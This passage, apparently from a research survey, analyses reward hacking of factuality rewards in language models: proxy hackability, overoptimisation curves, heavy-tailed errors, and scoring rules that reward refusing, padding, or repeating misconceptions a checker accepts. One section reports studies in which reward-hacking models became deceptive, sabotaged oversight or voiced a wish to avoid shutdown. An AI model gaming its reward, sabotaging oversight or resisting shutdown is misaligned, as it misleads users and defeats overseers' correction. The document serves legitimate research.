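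Their condition for this is that, at some point in training, the shift of accepted answers towards wrong ones lowers correctness more than the higher acceptance rate raises it. They identify two forces behind the shift. First, accepted errors receive reward in proportion to how common they already are, which helps them become more common. Second, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may raise the probability of accepted errors even more, for instance if correct answers and accepted errors are written in the same confident style. This second force can also work in the opposite direction and stop accepted errors from becoming more common.

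The training log can't show whether the checker has accepted wrong answers. The same checker could return the same labels whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong, and the model would then receive the same updates and produce the same log. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only this log can distinguish the two cases, and that no adjustment based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Their proof assumes a checker that never rejects a correct answer. Factuality checkers often do reject correct answers, but allowing for this only adds to what can't be determined from the log. Correctness labels have to come from outside the log, for example from an audit of a sample of accepted answers.

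This result applies directly to an all-or-nothing factuality reward, which is also either 1 or 0. Keeping a reward between 0 and 1 does not stop it from rising while correctness falls. Moya and colleagues also produced this pattern in a language model, where an audit-based correction reversed it.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if there is at least one pair of policies (ways of behaving, here two versions of a model) where switching from one to the other raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward.

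In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because no list that scores higher on the proxy is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

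Almost no proxy is unhackable when policies can involve chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all such policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Suppose, for example, that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0 on both the proxy and the true reward, but a third policy scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward. A policy that follows the best one 55% of the time and the worst one otherwise scores 0.55 on both. Switching from this mixture to the third policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

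The theorem assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Text generation with a length limit fits these assumptions if the state includes everything written so far. Language models are stochastic policies, since they choose their words partly by chance. The reward's range doesn't matter because hackability depends only on how rewards rank policies. Factual precision is hackable for anyone who prefers the seven-claim biography of Teixeira to the three-claim one, because precision ranks the three-claim biography higher.

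The theorem still holds when restricted to policies that already score well on the proxy. With a finite set of policies, though, there is always a proxy that can't be hacked and is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. A developer choosing among five saved versions of a model is therefore in a better position than one who lets training search freely, but the theorem does not guarantee that factual precision is such a proxy.

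Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, since training may never reach the harmful pair of policies. They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical one, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Whether a result counts as reward hacking then depends on what the true reward is. For example, Meta's offline training raised factual precision, but a judge usually preferred the starting model's answers. This is reward hacking if the true reward is the judge's preferences, but an improvement if it is factual precision.

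### Curves of rising and falling quality

Gao and colleagues measured how far a model can be optimised against a proxy before true quality declines. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models to predict its preferences. They then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold model's score.

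They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted these curves to the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the starting model, α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly further optimisation erodes it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen here for illustration, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and R returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000.

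"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links regressional Goodhart to the gap between the early gains in the proxy and gold scores, and extremal Goodhart mainly to β. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, as expected if they were harder to exploit. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. It made training settle sooner, much like stopping early, though the researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

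*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar offline methods, which train no separate reward model. It used the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, as the true reward. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse. This is a reason for caution about Meta's offline training, although Meta corrected for length differently, by matching the lengths of paired answers.

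Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which the 2022 curves had not captured in a formula. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model risks overoptimisation. More data helps slowly. If K is not the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

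They tested how peak reward depends on data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%, too close to favour either. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that peak reward grows slowly with M than that it follows the exact formula.

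None of these three studies used a factuality reward, and applying their formulas to a rate requires caution. The best-of-n curve falls without limit at large distances, which a score between 0 and 1 can't do, and the theory of Aouad and colleagues assumes normally distributed rewards, which have no upper bound. A true score that is a rate could still rise and then fall, but the formulas could describe it only over part of its range. The gold model also supplied the labels for the proxies, so the curves show what happens when a proxy imperfectly copies its labels. The curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. For a factuality reward, that gap includes usefulness, which factuality labels don't measure.

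### Stopping before quality falls

If true quality rises before it falls, a developer could try to stop optimising at the peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested random pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. As they optimised the proxy increasingly hard, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This decline occurred even though they measured the true reward on a bounded scale, from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best.

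One explanation of Goodhart failure is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point in a solid with flat faces, and each reward to a direction. Inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also improves the true reward, as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can only continue along the surface, possibly in a direction that lowers the true reward. A language model trained on its error rate could reach such a face once it has removed the errors it can identify. The easiest way to raise precision further may then be to drop useful claims.

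The geometry implies that training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour falls below a threshold, which depends on the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. In tests, this rule prevented every decline in true reward. However, it often stops training too early, because it stops as soon as any candidate for the true reward within that angle of the proxy could fall. The loss averaged between 10% and 44% of the attainable true reward, depending on the environment.

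The guarantee holds only if the assumed angle is large enough. To apply the rule to factual precision, a developer would first have to estimate how far precision departs from what users want, by having people judge a sample of answers for both truth and usefulness. If the estimate were too low, the model could do as badly as with no stopping rule. The developer could not rely on a plateau in measured precision instead, because useful detail may have started to disappear long before it.

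### Rare answers with very large rewards

The usual defence against overoptimisation is the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. They show that the penalty can fail completely when X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially.

With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an enormous average reward while hardly changing. Suppose one kind of nonsense earns a reward of one million and appears in one in a billion of the starting model's answers. If training raises its frequency to one in a million, the average reward rises by about 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.000006. Nearly all answers are unchanged, so true quality has not improved. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches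 a related result without a KL penalty. The effect is weak with normally distributed errors, but if the errors have a thicker power-law tail than the goal, higher scores go with worse outcomes among the highest-scoring options.

Factual precision can't have this problem, because no answer can score above 1. In the example, the same change in frequency would add at most 0.000001 to the average. To raise average precision by 22 points, a model has to shift at least 22% of its probability to different answers, so any gaming that raises the average substantially must be common enough to appear in a modest random sample. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Rewards that add up supported claims, such as the net score or Meta's detail term, lack this guarantee, though a limit on answer length keeps them finite too.

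A small KL divergence also limits how far true quality can fall. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 limits the loss to ten percentage points. But picking the best of ten answers already gives a KL divergence of about 1.4, which raises the limit to 84 points, so the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful.

Their reassuring result does not carry over to a rate either. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality grow without limit. That requires quality to have no upper bound, but a rate is bounded. Independence is also doubtful for factuality, because the checker's mistakes depend on how obscure or how widely repeated a claim is. In one of their counterexamples without independence, the errors average zero at every level of quality but vary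 only among mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and optimisation brings no gain.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They suspect that the declines Gao and colleagues saw came from errors linked to quality. Overoptimisation of a factuality reward would probably have the same cause.

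A bounded reward also has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to avoid very large losses. Similarly, a rate counts every error equally, however serious it is. In a medical answer with 50 claims, a fatal dosing mistake and a wrong publication date each lower factual precision by two percentage points.

### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

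Several experiments have tested whether a model that learns to exploit one reward also misbehaves elsewhere. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to hack its reward became, during training, more deceptive about its use of tools and more inclined to sabotage oversight, while both tendencies declined in a comparison model. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of mostly harmless gaming, and some then expressed a wish to avoid being shut down. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that sabotage and deception emerged in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. None of the three used a factuality reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* came closest, because it tested whether a model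 invented impossible facts after learning to hack, but it treated hallucination as a possible result of the hacking rather than its target.

It is hard to predict whether learning to pad or refuse would also lead to wider misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training prompt described exploiting the reward as acceptable, which suggests that it depends on the model treating what it does as cheating. If so, padding should lead to less of it than cheating on code does, because adding a few obvious facts to a biography looks like ordinary bad writing, while faking a passing test is plainly cheating. Testing this would require training a model on a factuality reward until it gamed the checker, then giving it the same tests of deception and sabotage.

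## Can a better scoring rule remove the incentive to game?

In the KnowRL and TruthRL experiments, the points given for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal strongly affected whether a model guessed or declined. Changing those points is far easier than improving a checker, so several groups have looked for a scoring rule under which a model scores highest by answering what it knows and admitting what it doesn't.

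### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They prove that a pretrained model generates errors at least twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is valid, apart from correction terms that are usually small. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

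A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it rarely does because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Under that rule, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a refusal has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer containing hallucinations.

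A companion post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model is ahead on accuracy, but a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would put the newer one ahead. With a penalty of one point, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

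The comparison shows that an accuracy ranking can hide a threefold difference in errors. It doesn't show that accuracy tests cause the errors, because the two models differ in many other ways. The TruthRL runs are better evidence about the cause, but they tested a training reward. Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with public leaderboards, which affect a model only through what developers choose to train and release. They call this a socio-technical problem and think adding more hallucination tests won't help much, because a developer whose model admits ignorance would do well on a few new tests but lose points on all the established ones.

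### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each question in the established tests. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. By the threshold rule for short questions, answering then raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but that would set the threshold at two thirds.)

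Penalties for wrong answers are not new. India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. What Kalai and colleagues add is an open rubric, meaning that the model can read the grading rule before it answers. To see why this matters, suppose the ten Teixeira claims are the answers to ten separate questions. The expected total scores are:

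| Questions answered | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7.34 | 4.68 | −16.60 |
| Seven surest | 6.14 | 5.28 | −1.60 |
| Three surest | 2.94 | 2.88 | 2.40 |

The best choice is different in each column. If a test keeps its penalty secret, a developer has to pick one row without knowing whether it will score best, and developers who picked differently will argue about whether the penalty is fair. A single model can choose the best row every time if the question states the penalty, and the exact values of t then matter less. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers. A model that ignores the instruction will give about the same answers at every threshold.

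The rule still depends on how accurately the model estimates its chance of being right. Suppose a model is 95% confident on questions it gets right 80% of the time. At t = 0.9, it will answer them and lose one point per question on average. OpenAI argues that judging one's own limits can be easier than knowing the answers. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori. But the post also points out that a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident it should be.

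Kalai and colleagues argue that access to a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because a test that scores only right and wrong still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing. They also concede that their three categories ignore how serious an error is and leave out other ways to express doubt, such as hedging or asking the user a question.

The framework has a bigger gap for long answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it could treat a biography with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they add that considering degrees of error would be natural. Under the simple version, the seven-claim biography of Teixeira, which has a 0.386 chance of being free of errors, would have an expected score of −0.23 at t = 0.5. The model would score higher by writing "I don't know", even though it could state three facts with near certainty.

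### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with the reward

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have long used. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

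If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

The last term is never positive and is zero when q = p, so the best report is the true probability, which scores p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A model with a 40% chance of being right about the date of Teixeira's citizenship scores 0.16 on average if it reports 40% confidence and −0.09 if it reports 90%.

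The reward needs both parts. With the Brier score alone, the same honest answer would lose 0.24 points on average, while an absurd date stated with zero confidence would lose nothing. The model could then earn the maximum by being wrong on purpose. Adding the point for correctness fixes this for the Brier score, but Damani and colleagues show that the logarithmic score, another common choice, can still reward deliberate errors. With natural logarithms and equal weights, an absurd answer would score higher on average than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65.

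A model never scores higher under this reward by declining to answer, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct scores slightly above zero on average if the model states its confidence as 1%. Whoever uses the model can then decide which answers to withhold. A medical service could show only answers with confidence above 90%, while a quiz app could show them all.

#### What the training achieved

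Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They also measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 on this measure is no better than chance. "Other tasks" is an average over six question sets that the models were not trained on.

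| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration gap | Correct ranked above wrong | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

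The combined reward cut the calibration gap on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The second row is a weak baseline because that model never had to state its confidence during training. For the third row, a stronger baseline, Damani and colleagues trained a second model just to predict whether the first was right. This did nearly as well as the combined reward on HotpotQA, but it requires running two large models.

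A small calibration gap can be less useful than it looks. A model that gave 62% confidence for every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA, but its confidence would not help a reader judge any particular answer. The reward discourages this. A model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence gets an average reward equal to the square of that accuracy, about 0.39 here, and it can get more only by giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. The trained model's average reward was about 0.41, calculated from its published accuracy and Brier score, so it had learned to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones only slightly. The ranking figure of 0.69 is consistent with this.

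On unfamiliar tasks, the calibration gap was still 0.21, so a user can't rely on a stated 80% there. Training on mathematics problems reduced the gap on a group of mathematics tests from 0.26 to 0.10. Using 500 worked examples to teach the model to discuss its uncertainty before reinforcement learning gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects then dropped sharply. Damani and colleagues also found that when a model answers the same question several times, weighting the answers by their stated confidence gives better results than weighting them equally. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

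### Full marks only for answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues designed their all-or-nothing reward for long answers as well as short ones. They took prompts from a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models and saved up to ten relevant web pages for each. During training, a search program picks the eight passages that best match the model's answer. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, then checks the whole answer against those passages, and the answer gets no reward if it finds any contradiction. Checking the answer in one pass made training two to four times faster than extracting and checking each claim with VeriScore.

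The results below are for Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two models. The long answers are biographies and descriptions of things that users had asked chatbots about. PopQA has short questions, often about obscure subjects, and GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a language model judges the answers.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong on PopQA | Wrong on GPQA | AlpacaEval win rate |
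|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7% |
| Quality, as rated by a language model | 65.4% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9% |

The paper reports 39.3% fewer hallucinations in long answers, which is a relative reduction. It also reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA, but these are differences in percentage points. The relative reductions are about 62% and 43%.

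Most of the improvement on short questions came from the trained model declining to answer, which it did on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. The published percentages imply that correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the model to make its best guess, it was as accurate as before training. It had kept its knowledge and could still use it when asked to guess, which is part of what behavioural calibration requires.

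The VeriScore model's win rate fell by 12.5 points, while the all-or-nothing model's hardly changed. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that a reward with partial credit is easier to exploit. They found that the VeriScore model wrote general, trivially true statements where the all-or-nothing model gave details. However, they describe no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, and in the Meta experiments such a term kept the win rate above 50%.

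Their tests of other rewards suggest that having only two values is not what matters most. When they turned VeriScore into a two-valued reward, giving 1 to answers with at least half their claims supported, answer quality still dropped. When they rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the model added correct but less relevant statements. When the checker rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model adopted a writing style that the checker scored higher. Only the reward that gave a single verdict on the whole answer, with no partial credit, avoided these problems.

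#### What keeps the model talking

Because "I don't know" earns the full reward, the reward itself gives the model no reason to write the seven-claim biography of Teixeira, which earns 0.386 on average. The KL penalty counteracts this incentive if it is strong enough. In an ablation, a penalty weight of 0.001 led to overly short answers and a lower AlpacaEval win rate, and a weight of 0.003 prevented this. The right weight seems to vary between models, because the main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 and kept its win rate. The ablation was presumably on the smaller Qwen3-4B, for which the chosen weight was 0.003.

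A rough calculation suggests that the KL penalty slows the model's shift toward refusing, but that refusing still raises the total reward. If the starting model declined one request in 1,000, a model that always declined would have a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from it. At a weight of 0.003, the penalty is 0.02 points, while replacing the seven-claim biography with a refusal gains more than 0.6. The training software applies the penalty token by token, so the exact numbers differ, but the gap is large. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped a run if the model's score on any of their tests of general ability fell by more than 10%. Unlike the reward, these tests measure usefulness directly.

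Within those limits, the model became briefer without becoming much less informative. Its biographies lost more than half their claims but almost none of the correct ones. Its AlpacaEval answers also became shorter, but its win rate barely changed, both with the length adjustment used in the table and without it (59.3%, compared with 59.4% before training).

### A public test that deducts points for errors

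The company Artificial Analysis runs a public test that follows part of Kalai and colleagues' advice. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no search tool. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong, but as the paper describes it, the prompt gives no confidence threshold.

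A language model sorts the answers into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The main score is

100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

which is the net score with a penalty of one point, so answering raises it only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The test also reports a hallucination rate, defined as

i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them instead of a partial answer or a refusal. It is easy to misread as the chance that a given answer is wrong. The news article *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the two would add up to 142% of the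 questions.

Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026 and removed those that had become too easy. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. The models' scores on the public and private questions differ by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that they have memorised the public ones.

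The next table compares two of these models with two from the 2025 version. Figures missing from the sources are calculated from the formulas, assuming that v1.1 kept them. The last column ignores partly correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Chance that an answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% | 58% |
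| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but it gives a wrong answer to about 69% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but declines far more of the ones it doesn't get right. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the higher net score if that penalty is less than about half a point.

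A model can have a low hallucination rate and still often be wrong when it answers. Among the 2025 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but when either model gave an answer, it was wrong slightly more than half the time. Haiku's rate was low because it declined most of the questions it didn't know the answer to. Declining is useful if another system can look up the answer, as Jackson and colleagues point out, but it doesn't make the answers Haiku does give more reliable.

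A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the lowest rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined almost everything. The net score handles such a model better, though not perfectly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that declining everything would have scored 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested in 2025. By September 2026, a score of 0 was far behind the leader, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 44.

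#### Two remaining loopholes

A model can again gain from being vague if partly correct answers have their own score. One question asks for the heating value of coke made from coal, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct, which scores zero, the same as a refusal. A model that is only 40% sure of the decimal does better to round, because a precise answer would lose 0.2 points on average. Rounding also lowers the hallucination rate whenever it replaces a wrong answer.

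The other loophole exists because the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. If a model turns a refusal into a correct answer, the number of wrong answers stays the same but the denominator shrinks, so its hallucination rate goes up. This can affect a model's overall ranking, because the company's general index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to the non-hallucination rate (presumably one minus the hallucination rate), according to Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. If Claude Fable 5.1 answered another 1% of the questions correctly instead of declining them, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose about 0.11 for its higher hallucination rate. A model that refused everything would get 5 of the 15 available points. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer has neither of these effects.

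### Long answers and unreliable checkers

Testing on short questions makes these fixes look more effective than they are. Each question has a reference answer that determines what counts as relevant, and the tester decides how many questions there are, so a model can't lower its error rate by adding easy claims. When a model writes a biography, it chooses both which facts to include and how many claims to make.

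Damani and colleagues tested their reward on single answers, but a designer could ask for a confidence after every claim in a biography and then either add up or average the rewards. If the model reports its true chances, each claim earns p² on average. For the Teixeira biographies, this gives the following results, alongside the whole-answer version of the stated penalty:

| Scoring rule | Three surest | Best seven | All ten | Ten plus 20 filler | No claims |
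|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated penalty on the whole answer, t = 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.23 | −0.95 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Confidence reward, added up | 2.88 | 5.44 | 5.92 | 25.52 | 0 |
| Confidence reward, averaged | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.85 | undefined |

Adding up the confidence rewards encourages the model to include even its doubtful claims, as long as it labels them as doubtful, so a reader would get the date of citizenship with a warning. But it also encourages padding, because each filler claim earns 0.98, more than any claim worth knowing except the three surest, which earn almost the same. Averaging the rewards brings back the incentives of factual precision, so the model drops its less certain claims or surrounds them with filler. The stated penalty discourages padding, as all-or-nothing scoring does, but also favours the shortest biography.

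None of the rules in the table measures relevance. When asked about Diego Suarez, the FactGRPO model wrote an essay on famous garden designers, which would earn the full all-or-nothing reward if it contained no errors. Developers would still need something like Meta's relevance term, or a KL penalty strong enough to keep the model on the subject.

The all-or-nothing reward also treats a claim that no document mentions as correct, because the checker looks only for contradictions. This avoids penalizing true but obscure claims, but it also lets through invented details about little-known people. Chen, Asai and colleagues' results suggest that the model did not exploit this much, since the error rate fell on a final test that counted unsupported claims as errors. The risk is probably greater for subjects with few web pages, and the researchers left out training prompts for which they found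 fewer than three documents.

When the checker makes mistakes, a confidence reward trains the model to predict the checker's verdicts. In the earlier example, the checker accepted 85% of true claims and 90% of the false claims that many websites repeat. A model that repeated a popular misconception with 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated against the checker's verdicts and would earn an average reward of 0.81. If it stated the truth with 85% confidence, it would earn an average of 0.72.

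A heavier penalty for errors makes this worse. At t = 0.5, the expected score is 0.8 for the misconception and 0.7 for the truth, both higher than the score for a refusal. At t = 0.88, the misconception's expected score is still positive, at about 0.17, but the truth's falls to −0.25. The model would then score highest by repeating the misconception, and would score higher by saying "I don't know" than by telling the truth.
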